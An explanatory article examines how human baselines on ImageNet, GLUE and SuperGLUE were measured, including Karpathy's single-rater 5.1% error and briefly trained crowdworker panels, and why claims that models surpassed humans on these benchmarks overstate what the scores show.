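# Disputed superhuman claims on ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and what they imply for claims about human moral raters

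## What a human baseline is and how a model comes to exceed it

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with recorded answers that researchers use to compare machine-learning systems. When a system scores higher than the baseline, its makers often report that it has surpassed humans, and readers often take this to mean that the system is better than people at seeing or at understanding language. A baseline can come from very few people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the human score on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, came from one person who had practised on 500 images. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks of English comprehension, the human score came mostly from crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through an online platform and had first practised on 20 or 30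 examples.

A statement that a system has passed the human baseline is a superhuman claim. On these three benchmarks the claims came in this order:

- February 2015, ImageNet. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for the human.
- Early July 2019, GLUE. The best system stood at 88.4 out of 100, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, noted. The human baseline, from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, was 87.1.
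- 2021, SuperGLUE. Systems passed the human baseline of 89.8. By the time Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reviewed the ranking, the humans were in eighth place.

Kaiming He and colleagues added that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. A higher score can be stronger or weaker evidence of greater ability, depending on what goes into the score.

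### How a benchmark works

The organisers of a benchmark collect items, such as photographs or pairs of sentences, and decide which answer to each counts as correct. Researchers call these answers the answer key, gold labels or ground truth. The organisers divide the items into three sets. A system learns from the training set, which includes the answers. Its developers use the development set (on ImageNet, the validation set), which also includes the answers, to check and adjust their work. For the test set, the organisers release the items but withhold the answers. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

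A team runs its finished system on the test items and uploads the output to the organisers' server, which compares it with the hidden answer key and computes a score. The leaderboard is the public ranking of these scores. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, the human baseline is ranked among the systems.

The test answers must stay secret because a system trained on them could repeat them. Even a team that never sees the answers can learn something about them by submitting many slightly different versions of its system and keeping whichever scores best, so SuperGLUE's organisers limit each user to two submissions a day and six a month. They also forbid teams from using the test items in any way while developing a system.

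The answer key is itself human work. ImageNet's organisers gathered candidate photographs for each category from search engines and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia. The workers voted on whether each photograph contained the object, and a photograph needed a convincing majority to enter the dataset. Harder categories needed more votes, so a good consensus might take five people for a Burmese cat and fewer for a cat. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

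The voters had an easier task than anyone who later takes the test. They had to say whether a photograph showed a whippet, whereas a system, or a person who provides the human baseline, has to choose "whippet" from 1,000 categories.

GLUE's organisers took their answer keys from existing datasets, whose labels come from different kinds of sources. The labels for grammatical acceptability come from books and articles on linguistic theory, while crowdworkers supplied those for MNLI, one of the tasks on inference between sentences. On each task, a system exceeds the human baseline when its answers match the key more often than those of the people who took the same test. When the key is wrong, a system that reproduces the error therefore scores higher on that item than a person who answers it correctly.

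### What the three benchmarks contain

ImageNet is short for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. Its 1,000 categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and no category contains another. Many are everyday things such as a banana or a cowboy boot, but 120 are breeds of dog. Each photograph has only one label, even when it shows several things, because listing every object in more than a million images would have cost too much.

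Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph with both a strawberry and an apple in it and the label "strawberry". A system has no means of knowing which of the two fruits the key contains. The organisers therefore allow five guesses per image, and the system is right if any one of them matches. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none does. If N is the number of images, Cᵢ the label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ the guesses, then

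top-5 error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. A list with "apple" first and "strawberry" fourth counts as a full success.

Top-1 accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of images for which the single best guess matches the key. The best single network of He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images, but its first guess was wrong on 21.59% of them, a top-1 accuracy of about 78%. The organisers found that both measures ranked the competing systems in the same order, so from 2012 they used top-5 error alone. They also gave the human error as a top-5 figure, so the 2015 contest compared how often the label was among five guesses.

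The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks into a single score for how well a system handles English sentences. In one item from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) task, a short text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The system has to decide whether the text implies the hypothesis that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The answer key gives "no". Reeve did have an accident, a fall from a horse in 1995, and many people remember it, but the text does not mention it. A rater who answers from memory gets the item wrong, so the test partly measures whether a person or a system has grasped the rule of the task.

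Two of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, RTE and a test of what a pronoun refers to, continue tasks from GLUE. In one item from another task, Word in Context (WiC), the system must determine whether "board" has the same sense in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and the correct answer is no.

| Task | Benchmark | What a system has to decide | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GLUE | whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence | Matthews correlation |
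| SST-2 | GLUE | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | accuracy |
| MRPC | GLUE | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | GLUE | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | GLUE | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | two correlations |
| MNLI | GLUE | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | accuracy |
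| QNLI | GLUE | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | accuracy |
| RTE | both | whether a text implies a hypothesis | accuracy |
| WNLI, WSC | GLUE, SuperGLUE | what a pronoun refers to | accuracy |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | the answer, yes or no, to a question about a passage | accuracy |
| CB | SuperGLUE | whether the writer or speaker is committed to an embedded clause | accuracy, F1 |
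| COPA | SuperGLUE | which of two sentences gives the cause or effect of a third | accuracy |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | which of several answers about a paragraph are true | F1, exact match |
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | which name fills a gap in a statement about a news article | F1, exact match |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | accuracy |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs have the same meaning, so a system that always outputs "yes" would be 68% accurate. F1 guards against this by combining the share of the system's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" items it finds. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing; leaderboards multiply it by 100. Exact match gives credit only for a fully correct answer.

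GLUE and SuperGLUE also have diagnostic sets that don't count toward the overall score. GLUE's has 1,100 inference items, which its makers built to test particular difficulties such as double negation. SuperGLUE keeps this set and adds Winogender, whose items come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, so a change in the system's answer reveals a bias. Some counts of SuperGLUE's tasks include the two diagnostic sets, which is why Tedeschi and colleagues give the total as ten rather than eight.

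SuperGLUE's organisers chose tasks partly for the gap between human and machine performance. They received about 30 proposals, tested a machine baseline and people on those that met their other criteria, and dropped any that were too easy for the machine or too hard for people without long training. This selection partly explains why humans had a wide lead at launch.

The overall score on GLUE and SuperGLUE is an unweighted average of the task scores; where a task has two measures, the organisers average those first. A single unusual task can therefore decide who is ahead. According to Nangia and Bowman, humans led BigBird, the best system on GLUE in May 2019, by 3.2 points overall. They led by 30.8 points on the pronoun task WNLI, where no system had yet done better than always choosing the more common answer. Because GLUE has nine tasks, WNLI contributed 3.4 points to the overall gap, more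 than the humans' entire lead. On the other eight tasks, humans and BigBird both averaged about 86.

By early July, new methods had raised the best machine result on WNLI from 65.1 to 90.4. A gain of that size on one task adds 2.8 points to the overall GLUE score, and the top overall score rose by 4.5 points in the same weeks. The system that then passed the human baseline outscored humans on four of the nine tasks. When Wang and colleagues introduced SuperGLUE, they pointed out that systems had reached 0.42 on the diagnostic set, measured by a three-way version of the Matthews correlation, compared with 0.80 for humans.

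### Four meanings of "human performance"

A human baseline can be the score of one rater, the average score of several raters working separately, the score of a panel's combined answer, or the score of the best rater available. These scores can differ by more than a model's claimed lead over humans.

ImageNet's 5.1% is the error of one rater. For the 0.80 on GLUE's diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of six researchers in language processing, who each labelled the same 100 items. For GLUE's 87.1, Nangia and Bowman had a panel of five crowdworkers answer each item and took the majority vote, the label that most of the five chose. If three of them reject the hypothesis about Christopher Reeve's accident and two accept it, the panel is right even though two of its members are wrong. A panel usually scores higher than its average member.

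Tedeschi and colleagues point to other parts of AI where systems were compared with the best humans available. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and its quiz system Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the television show *Jeopardy!*. Tedeschi and colleagues write that researchers on language benchmarks have tended to estimate the human level naively or vaguely and to treat it as something a system simply has to beat.

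A model can exceed one human baseline and fall short of another. Russakovsky and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet competition, with two people. The first, A1, had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet. The second, A2, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0% on 258 images, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

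Both people had labelled 204 of the images. On these, their individual error rates averaged 8.6%, calculated from the published counts, while the network's was 4.9%. At least one of the two people was right on all but 2.4% of the images, but that is a best case, since a real pair would have to decide whom to believe whenever they disagreed. The same 204 images could therefore be used to claim that the network beat the average human rater or that two humans together could halve its error.

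A human baseline can depend on who the raters are, even when their answers are combined in the same way. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 66.4, while the majority vote of five doctoral students in linguistics had earlier scored 71.3 on a different sample. A system that scored 69 would be above the first baseline and below the second.

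SuperGLUE's overall human score, 89.8, combines two of the meanings of "human baseline". On most tasks the human score is based on a majority vote, but on WiC it is the average of individual scores, which ranged from 79 to 82. The five leading systems that Tedeschi and colleagues list all scored between 77 and 78 on WiC, below the 80 that humans averaged even without a majority vote.

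## One trained expert: the 5.1% human error on ImageNet

The human baseline on ImageNet came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford laboratory that organised the competition. In 2014 Google's network, GoogLeNet, won with an error of 6.7% on the full test set, and Karpathy thought the result would only make sense next to a human score. About four years earlier he had tested himself on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, compared with ImageNet's thousand. His accuracy was 94%, when the best system reached 77%.

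The formal account of his test is a section that he contributed to the paper by Russakovsky and colleagues. A blog post, Karpathy (2014), *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, adds the failed attempts that came first. (A ConvNet is a convolutional neural network, the type of system that GoogLeNet was.)

### Why untrained people did badly

Karpathy built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, and the rater clicked on five categories. Each came with 13 example photographs from the training set, so the rater could see what an unfamiliar category, such as Kelpie, looked like. Related categories, such as motor vehicles, were grouped together, and the rater could scroll through the list or search it by text.

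A person can recognise an object and still fail this test because they don't know the list has a category for it. Russakovsky and colleagues call this class unawareness and describe it as the most common error of untrained raters. The text search helps little because it only finds a category the rater has already thought of.

Karpathy and his colleagues considered hiring crowdworkers and then undergraduates, but he instead organised a labelling session for the experts in his own laboratory. Even people who had worked with the categories for a while found the task extremely hard. He then changed the labelling page, using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100. People still overlooked the right categories, and their error rates reached 13 to 15%. Karpathy decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to go through the long training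 himself.

Karpathy's 500 practice images came from the validation set, and the researchers drew the 1,500 test images at random. He averaged about one image a minute, or 25 hours for the test images alone, and writes that he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. Some images took a moment, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes of concentrated effort.

Karpathy and his colleagues also persuaded a second expert to spend a few hours on the task. In the paper, Karpathy is A1 and the second expert is A2.

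People without any practice do worse than either. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people tried Karpathy's page and got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. Their median error was 19%, almost four times Karpathy's. The five were staff and friends rather than a random sample, and with no time limit, each stopped when they ran out of patience.

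### The two raters' scores

| | A1 (Karpathy) | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Rater and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the rater right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Rater's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Karpathy made 76 errors and GoogLeNet 102. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Russakovsky and colleagues used a z-test, which divides the gap between two error rates by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

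z = (g − h) / √(2m(1 − m)/n).

Here g is GoogLeNet's error rate, h is the human's, m is the average of g and h, and n is the number of images. The result is about 2.0, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.022. If GoogLeNet and the human were equally accurate, the human would lead by at least this much in about 2% of such tests.

The formula assumes that Karpathy and GoogLeNet labelled different images, but they labelled the same ones. Only the 118 images that exactly one of them got right can show which was more accurate, and Karpathy got 72 of these right. If the two were equally accurate, he would do at least that well in about one test in a hundred (calculated from the counts in the table). The evidence that he beat GoogLeNet is therefore somewhat stronger than the published p-value suggests.

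A2's error rate was much higher than GoogLeNet's. A2 overlooked the right category in 48.8% of those errors. Without them, A2's error rate would have been about 6%, close to GoogLeNet's.

Karpathy was more accurate than A2 even on the same photographs. Of the 204 images that both labelled, Karpathy missed 11 (5.4%) and A2 missed 24 (11.8%). Only five images were missed by both, which gives the best-case or "optimistic" error of 2.4%, and the researchers considered the answer key wrong on two of those. A2 had a fifth of Karpathy's practice but correctly labelled six of the 11 images that he missed.

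Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that a person needs significant training to be competitive on ImageNet. That is plausible, but comparing two people can't show how much of the gap came from training. Karpathy had also designed the page, and he may have been more patient than A2. He labelled almost six times as many test images, which gave him more time to learn the list.

### What the expert got wrong

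The researchers went through the errors on the 1,500 images by hand and sorted them by cause. The main causes were these:

| Cause | Karpathy's 76 errors | GoogLeNet's 102 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related categories, such as breeds of dog | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Rater unaware that the category was on the list | 18 (24%) | does not apply |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
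| Too few example photographs | 4 (5%) | does not apply |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 (6%) |

The first two rows account for 46 of Karpathy's 76 errors, and neither has much to do with eyesight in the everyday sense. Most people can see that an animal is a dog without being able to name its breed. Russakovsky and colleagues note that when an error came from unawareness of a category, it was usually clear that the category fitted the photograph once someone pointed it out. Without the 18 unawareness errors, Karpathy's error rate would have been 3.9%. The researchers expected specialists to do much better on breeds and species, and further practice to reduce unawareness.

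The errors from too few examples are similar. If all 13 photographs of a Kelpie show a black dog, a rater may decide that a brown Kelpie is some other breed. GoogLeNet learned from the full training set, which averaged well over a thousand images per category.

GoogLeNet had trouble with things that people find easy. It missed about 22 images because the object was small or thin, such as sunglasses on a standing person or an ant on the stem of a flower. Karpathy missed none for that reason. A person can identify a quill from a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand, because the position of the hand makes a quill likely. GoogLeNet also failed on a computer-generated scorpion and on the shadow of a child on a swing.

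A top-5 error rate counts all these failures equally. A network could therefore beat Karpathy's error rate by classifying dogs, birds and snakes well, and still miss objects that any child would recognise.

### How 5.1% became "human-level performance"

Russakovsky and colleagues expected people to need great effort, expertise and time to stay ahead of the best systems. Within about five months, two teams reported error rates below 5.1%. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reached 4.94% in February 2015 with a new type of artificial neuron and a better way of setting a network's initial weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reached 4.82% the same month with a method that rescales the inputs to a network's layers during training. Both teams took the human figure from Russakovsky and colleagues and tested no people themselves.

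The wording became more general as others took up the figure. Karpathy called it "my own error" in his blog post, but on the public version of the labelling page he attributed it to "our best annotators", although he was the only one of the two annotators to reach it. Kaiming He and colleagues called it "human-level performance" in their abstract and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in their title. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote in their abstract that their system was "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", though they called this accuracy "estimated" in the body of the paper.

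Microsoft publicised its result on 10 February 2015 with a post by Eckel (2015), *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*. Eckel wrote that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the objects in the challenge, and attributed the estimated 5.1% error to "humans" without mentioning that it was one man's score.

The change of wording matters because the two comparisons need different evidence. Russakovsky and colleagues wanted to show that a trained human could beat GoogLeNet, and one successful human is enough for that. The 2015 claims were that systems could beat humans, but a system that beats one person may still be worse than another. A2's six extra correct answers were already a sign that people could improve on Karpathy's score.

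The system from Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft also beat the human baseline by a tiny margin, 0.16 percentage points. The two human raters differed by 6.9 points, about 43 times as much. Karpathy made 76 errors on 1,500 images. With 74, his error rate would have been 4.93%, below Microsoft's 4.94%. With 72, it would have been 4.80%, below Ioffe and Szegedy's as well. Neither team tested whether its lead over him could be due to chance, and the sampling uncertainty from 1,500 images is several times larger than either lead.

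The comparison in February 2015 was also uneven because each of the two record scores came from combining the outputs of six networks, while Karpathy worked alone. The two teams' best single networks had errors of 5.71% and 5.82% on the validation images, both worse than Karpathy's 5.1%. This objection soon stopped applying to later systems. By December 2015 a single network, ResNet, had an error of 4.49% on the validation images, and AI Impacts uses that result to date when machines passed trained humans.

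### The caveats of 2015

He et al. accurately described the human baseline as the work of one well-trained rater. They also cautioned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", because machines still made obvious errors on common objects from daily life, in cases that are trivial for people.

The results from Kaiming He and colleagues show the same unevenness. Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories. It recognised a komondor (a breed of dog) and a coucal (a bird), which most people could not name. Yet it failed on 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. They attributed these failures to photographs with several objects, small objects and wide variation within a category.

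Eckel's post repeats the caveat. It also quotes Jian Sun, one of the four researchers, who explained that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, which computers can still get wrong, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart. Readers who reached Sun's example would have had a fair idea of what the system could do, which they could not have got from the paper's title.

Karpathy added a note to his blog post on 14 February 2015, after several teams had reported scores better than his. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote. "It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise. His own 5.1% was one point on the curve, and the error rate of up to 15% for his colleagues, who had almost no training and less patience, was another. From the types of error he had made, he estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get down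 to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. This was an informed guess, since nobody had assembled such a group, but the two record scores of February 2015 were well short of what he thought people could do.

He was blunter in June in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015), a discussion on the forum Hacker News of an article about networks that mistook such a sofa for a big cat. He described the baseline as the work of one labeller, "me, incidentally", with a fixed amount of training and slightly above-average determination. He complained that the media had turned this into news of superhuman AI, which made many researchers cringe. He thought no one in the field really believed that these networks could see better than people.

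### How demanding the baseline was

We know the weaknesses of the 5.1% figure largely because Russakovsky and colleagues published them. They reported how much each rater practiced and how many images each one labeled, and they included A2's poor result when they could have left it out. They also counted the errors by cause and estimated how many labels in their sample were wrong. In their conclusion, they say that specialist raters and more practice could improve the human score, and suggest that several people together would do better still.

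The test was fair in important respects. Karpathy labelled real test images and had the same five guesses as the machines. His sample seems to have been about as hard as the full test set, since GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on his sample and 6.7% on the full set. He had also practised far more than the crowdworkers behind most of the later human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Karpathy also set himself a high standard, because he was trying to get close to GoogLeNet and gave up on approaches that left people far behind it. If the organisers had used untrained people seeing the list for the first time, machines would probably have passed the human baseline years before anyone claimed they had. AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, had an error of 15.3%, already lower than the 19% median of the five people in AI Impacts' informal test.

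It is harder to say how well the best people could do, because hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, and so it has no equivalent of chess or quiz champions. AI Impacts therefore treats Karpathy's score as the best available figure for a trained human, but notes that nobody knows what a highly talented and well-trained person would achieve. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) later tested five trained people and found that only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of them.

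## Crowdworkers after brief training: the GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines

The crowdworkers behind GLUE's human baseline practised on 20 items per task, far fewer than the 500 images Karpathy practised on before he took the ImageNet test. Nangia and Bowman of New York University recruited them in 2019 through Hybrid, an online platform similar to Mechanical Turk, to find out how much room for improvement remained on GLUE. The best model's average score had risen from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in about a year.

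### Twenty practice items per task

A worker who signed up for one of the nine tasks first answered 20 items drawn at random from the development set, five to a page. Each page linked to short instructions and a list of frequently asked questions, which covered points such as whether the possible answers were about equally common. A button at the bottom of the page showed the correct answers, with the worker's mistakes in red. Workers had to get at least 65% right to go on to the main job, which paid about $17 an hour, compared with $7.60 for the practice.

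This pass mark was a weak filter. Workers could press the button, correct their answers and move on, and the platform could not fully prevent this. On a task with two equally common answers, someone guessing at random would reach the required 13 out of 20 about 13% of the time. Nangia and Bowman deliberately set the mark low to encourage a reasonable effort.

For the main round of annotation, the researchers drew 500 test items at random for each task. WNLI has only 147 test items, and they used 145 because they lost two to a data preparation error. Five different workers answered each item, and the researchers took the majority vote. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, about 2% of the items ended in a tie, and the researchers chose the tied label that was more common in the development set. On STS-B, where workers rated the similarity of two sentences, they averaged the five ratings.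 GLUE's organisers then scored the results privately.

The panels averaged 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and 83.9 for BigBird, the leading system. People outscored both systems on six of the nine tasks. They scored lower than both on MRPC and the Quora question pairs (QQP), which test whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, and on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question. The QNLI comparison with BigBird was uneven because the organisers had revised that test after the workers finished. BigBird used the revised version, and switching to it alone raised BERT's score by 1.6 points.

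The panels got 95.9% of WNLI, the pronoun task on which every system had failed, right after the same short practice as on the other tasks, so the test items made sense to people. Several teams had suggested that the task was broken, and they had some grounds for complaint about the training and development sets. Wang and colleagues later explained that sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with the opposite answer, so a system that memorised the training items could do worse than chance on the development set.

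Nangia and Bowman called their figure "a conservative estimate" in the paper's title, meaning that people could probably do better. The workers were not experts and had little time to learn what each task required. The estimate suited the researchers' question, since a system certainly has room to improve if briefly trained workers outscore it. But it is a poor basis for a superhuman claim, because a system can exceed it and still do worse than people with more practice or clearer instructions.

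### Why people lost on the Quora questions

People trailed the models by the most on QQP. The human panels were 80.4% accurate, compared with 89.3% for BERT and 89.6% for BigBird. The gap in F1 was wider, with 59.5 for the panels and 72.1 for BERT.

Nobody would expect adults to be worse than a 2018 language model at noticing that two English questions mean the same thing. The difficulty was in finding out what the answer key counted as the same. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material that the makers of the dataset had used, and they could not work out simple instructions that matched the labels. They published 25 pairs drawn at random from the development set. Five of them, in paraphrase, give an idea of the problem:

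| What the first question asks | What the second question asks | Same meaning, according to the key? |
|---|---|---|
| how to get ready for a job interview | how to get ready for a first job interview | yes |
| how people can tell that they are in love | how people can tell love from mere attraction | yes |
| whether the writer should leave the USA for India | nothing definite: it is just the phrase "Moving from usA to India?" | yes |
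| which European countries let Indians attend university mostly free of charge | which countries educate Indian students free of charge | no |
| why the writer is unable to ask questions on Quora | whether people may ask anything they like on Quora | no |

In both pairs, one question asks about a special case of the other's subject. The answer key marks the questions about a job interview and a first job interview as equivalent, but the questions about countries and European countries as different. A thoughtful person could defend either decision, but 20 examples are unlikely to teach anyone how the next such pair is labeled.

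BERT had 364,000 examples to learn from. To see how much its lead depended on having so many, Nangia and Bowman repeated its fine-tuning with only 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples per task. In fine-tuning, a model that has already learned from large amounts of general text is trained further on examples of one task.

| Task | Human panel, 20 practice items each | BERT, 500 examples | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 5,000 | BERT, full training set |
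|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 80.4 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 89.3 (364,000) |
| MRPC | 80.8 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 85.4 (all 3,700) | 85.4 (3,700) |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 92.7 (108,000) |
| MNLI, first test set | 92.0 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 86.7 (393,000) |
| Average of all nine tasks | 87.1 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 | 80.5 |

With 1,000 examples, BERT scored below the panels on every task, including QQP, although it still had 50 times as many examples as each worker. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to overtake them on QQP. BERT's results on MNLI and RTE, the two tasks on inference between sentences, show the same dependence on the number of training examples without any retraining. People did about equally well on both tasks, but BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples.

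The experiment is good evidence that BERT's lead on QQP came from long exposure to that dataset's labels, but weaker evidence about what people could have achieved. Nangia and Bowman thought workers might learn the finer points of the labels from more examples but did not test this, so nobody knows whether a person who had studied 1,000 pairs would have reached 89%. The workers also had two advantages that BERT lacked, written instructions and a lifetime of using language.

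BERT was plainly the better choice for reproducing Quora's labels, and for that purpose it is fair to count only the score, however many examples BERT learned from. That argument is much weaker if the score is supposed to show whether BERT or the crowdworkers understand the questions better.

### Unanimous panels and expert raters

Nangia and Bowman also looked at the items on which all five workers gave the same answer. They reasoned that workers may disagree because the instructions don't cover the case, or because they understand the task but find the item hard. BERT had learned the labels from many examples, so only difficulty should affect it. If removing the items workers disagreed on raised their scores much more than BERT's, unclear instructions had probably caused some of the disagreement.

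People did improve more than BERT. Their average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. On QQP, human accuracy rose 9.0 points to 89.4% and BERT's rose 3.2 points to 92.5%, cutting BERT's lead by about two thirds. On MRPC and QNLI, the human panels moved from behind BERT to slightly ahead of it.

These figures support the researchers' explanation, but 93.7 should not replace 87.1 as the human baseline. Items were kept only if the workers agreed on them, and a unanimous panel is more likely to be right than a divided one for many reasons, including the absence of careless clicks. No items were removed because BERT had low confidence in its answers.

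On QQP, even when all five workers agreed, their answer differed from the key on more than one item in ten. Individuals' chance mistakes rarely coincide like that, so either the workers shared a misunderstanding of the rule or the key was wrong on some of these items. We can't determine which from their scores alone.

Expertise helped on CoLA, the grammar task, where the doctoral students in linguistics scored 71.3 and the crowdworkers 66.4. Alex Warstadt and colleagues had tested the students on 200 sentences in 2018. Besides having a sharper ear for English, the students benefited from labels that came from their own field's literature, whereas the crowdworkers' instructions told them to decide whether a native speaker had said the sentence. A native speaker can easily say something that a linguist would mark as ungrammatical. The two panels saw different sentences, so the 4.9-point gap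 is only a rough measure of the effect of expertise.

The choice between these baselines soon affected whether models or people were ahead. In October 2019 the best published system scored 69.2 on CoLA, above the crowdworkers and below the linguists. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) then reported 71.6 for T5, a large model from Google, which put it narrowly above both. This gave some support to the claim that machines had passed the linguists on this task, which had lacked support in September.

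### How SuperGLUE's organisers measured people

Nangia and Bowman also helped build SuperGLUE, and its team adapted their procedure. According to Wang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers, paid an average of $23.75 an hour, answered up to 30 practice items from the development set and checked each answer against the key. To qualify for the main job, workers had to complete at least five items and score at or above the practice round's median score.

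The median cut-off was stricter than GLUE's 65% because it excluded the lower half of workers however well they had done. But a worker could qualify after only five items. The practice page also showed workers the correct answer before they submitted their own, so the qualifying scores may have had the same weakness as GLUE's.

Five qualified workers then answered each item in a random sample of 100 from the test set, and their majority votes gave the human score. For WSC, SuperGLUE's pronoun task, they answered all 146 test items. The 100-item samples were a fifth the size of GLUE's, which matters when leads are fractions of a point.

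On CommitmentBank (CB), the workers used a scale from 1 to 7 to judge how certain a speaker was about a statement, and the researchers then reduced the seven points to three labels. The workers practised on items that SuperGLUE leaves out because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the practice items were harder than the test items.

Only four of the eight human scores, those for BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, came from this procedure. The team took the RTE score from Nangia and Bowman, and the WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD scores from the papers that introduced those datasets. The overall baseline of 89.8 therefore averages results from several groups of people who worked under different conditions. The human score on MultiRC also comes from a smaller test set than the one SuperGLUE uses for systems, because the dataset was released in stages.

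The team ran the same kind of test on tasks it later rejected, and BERT beat people on several of them. On PAWS-Wiki, a test of whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT was 91.9% accurate and the human panel 84%. On a set of insincere questions from Quora, BERT's F1 score was 67.2 and the human score was 66.7. On a dataset of reactions to news stories, BERT's estimates of distress correlated with the answer key at 0.55, compared with 0.35 for people's estimates.

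BERT outscored the human baseline on candidate SuperGLUE tasks, including one on judging human distress, but Wang and colleagues did not claim that its judgment was superhuman. They called their human scores "admittedly conservative", noted that such scores depend on clear instructions and on the workers' engagement and ability, and left the tasks out. The same caution applies to the tasks they kept. A human score of 100 on COPA and WSC is evidence that the workers understood what to do, but 89.0 on BoolQ could reflect either the limits of human reading or the short practice round.

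### Microsoft passes the GLUE baseline

On 6 June 2019, Microsoft reported that its Multi-Task Deep Neural Network (MT-DNN) had scored 87.6 on GLUE, making it the first system to pass the human baseline of 87.1. In a comparison dated 24 May, Nangia and Bowman had found people still ahead of BigBird, an earlier version of MT-DNN, so people's lead over the best system lasted less than two more weeks. A month after Microsoft's report, the XLNet system reached 88.4, the score Wang and colleagues used to show that GLUE had become too easy.

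The improvement came mainly from WNLI. Microsoft's announcement illustrates the task with a well-known sentence, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", in which "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Microsoft's new method measured how close in meaning the pronoun was to each candidate noun, and it raised the WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0.

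This added 2.7 points to the overall average, more than five times MT-DNN's final lead over the human baseline. MT-DNN was still 6.9 points behind people on WNLI, but it had already passed them on MRPC, QQP and QNLI, the same three tasks where BERT had been ahead. Its overall lead therefore depended on tasks where Nangia and Bowman had good reason to think the human score was too low.

Microsoft worded its announcement with some care. It wrote in the headline that MT-DNN achieved a "human performance estimate", called that figure conservative in the text, and described the result as a milestone toward the goal of understanding natural language. Synced's news report *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* (2019) omitted the qualification and gave the human score as 85.1 instead of 87.1, which inflated MT-DNN's lead from 0.5 points to 2.5.

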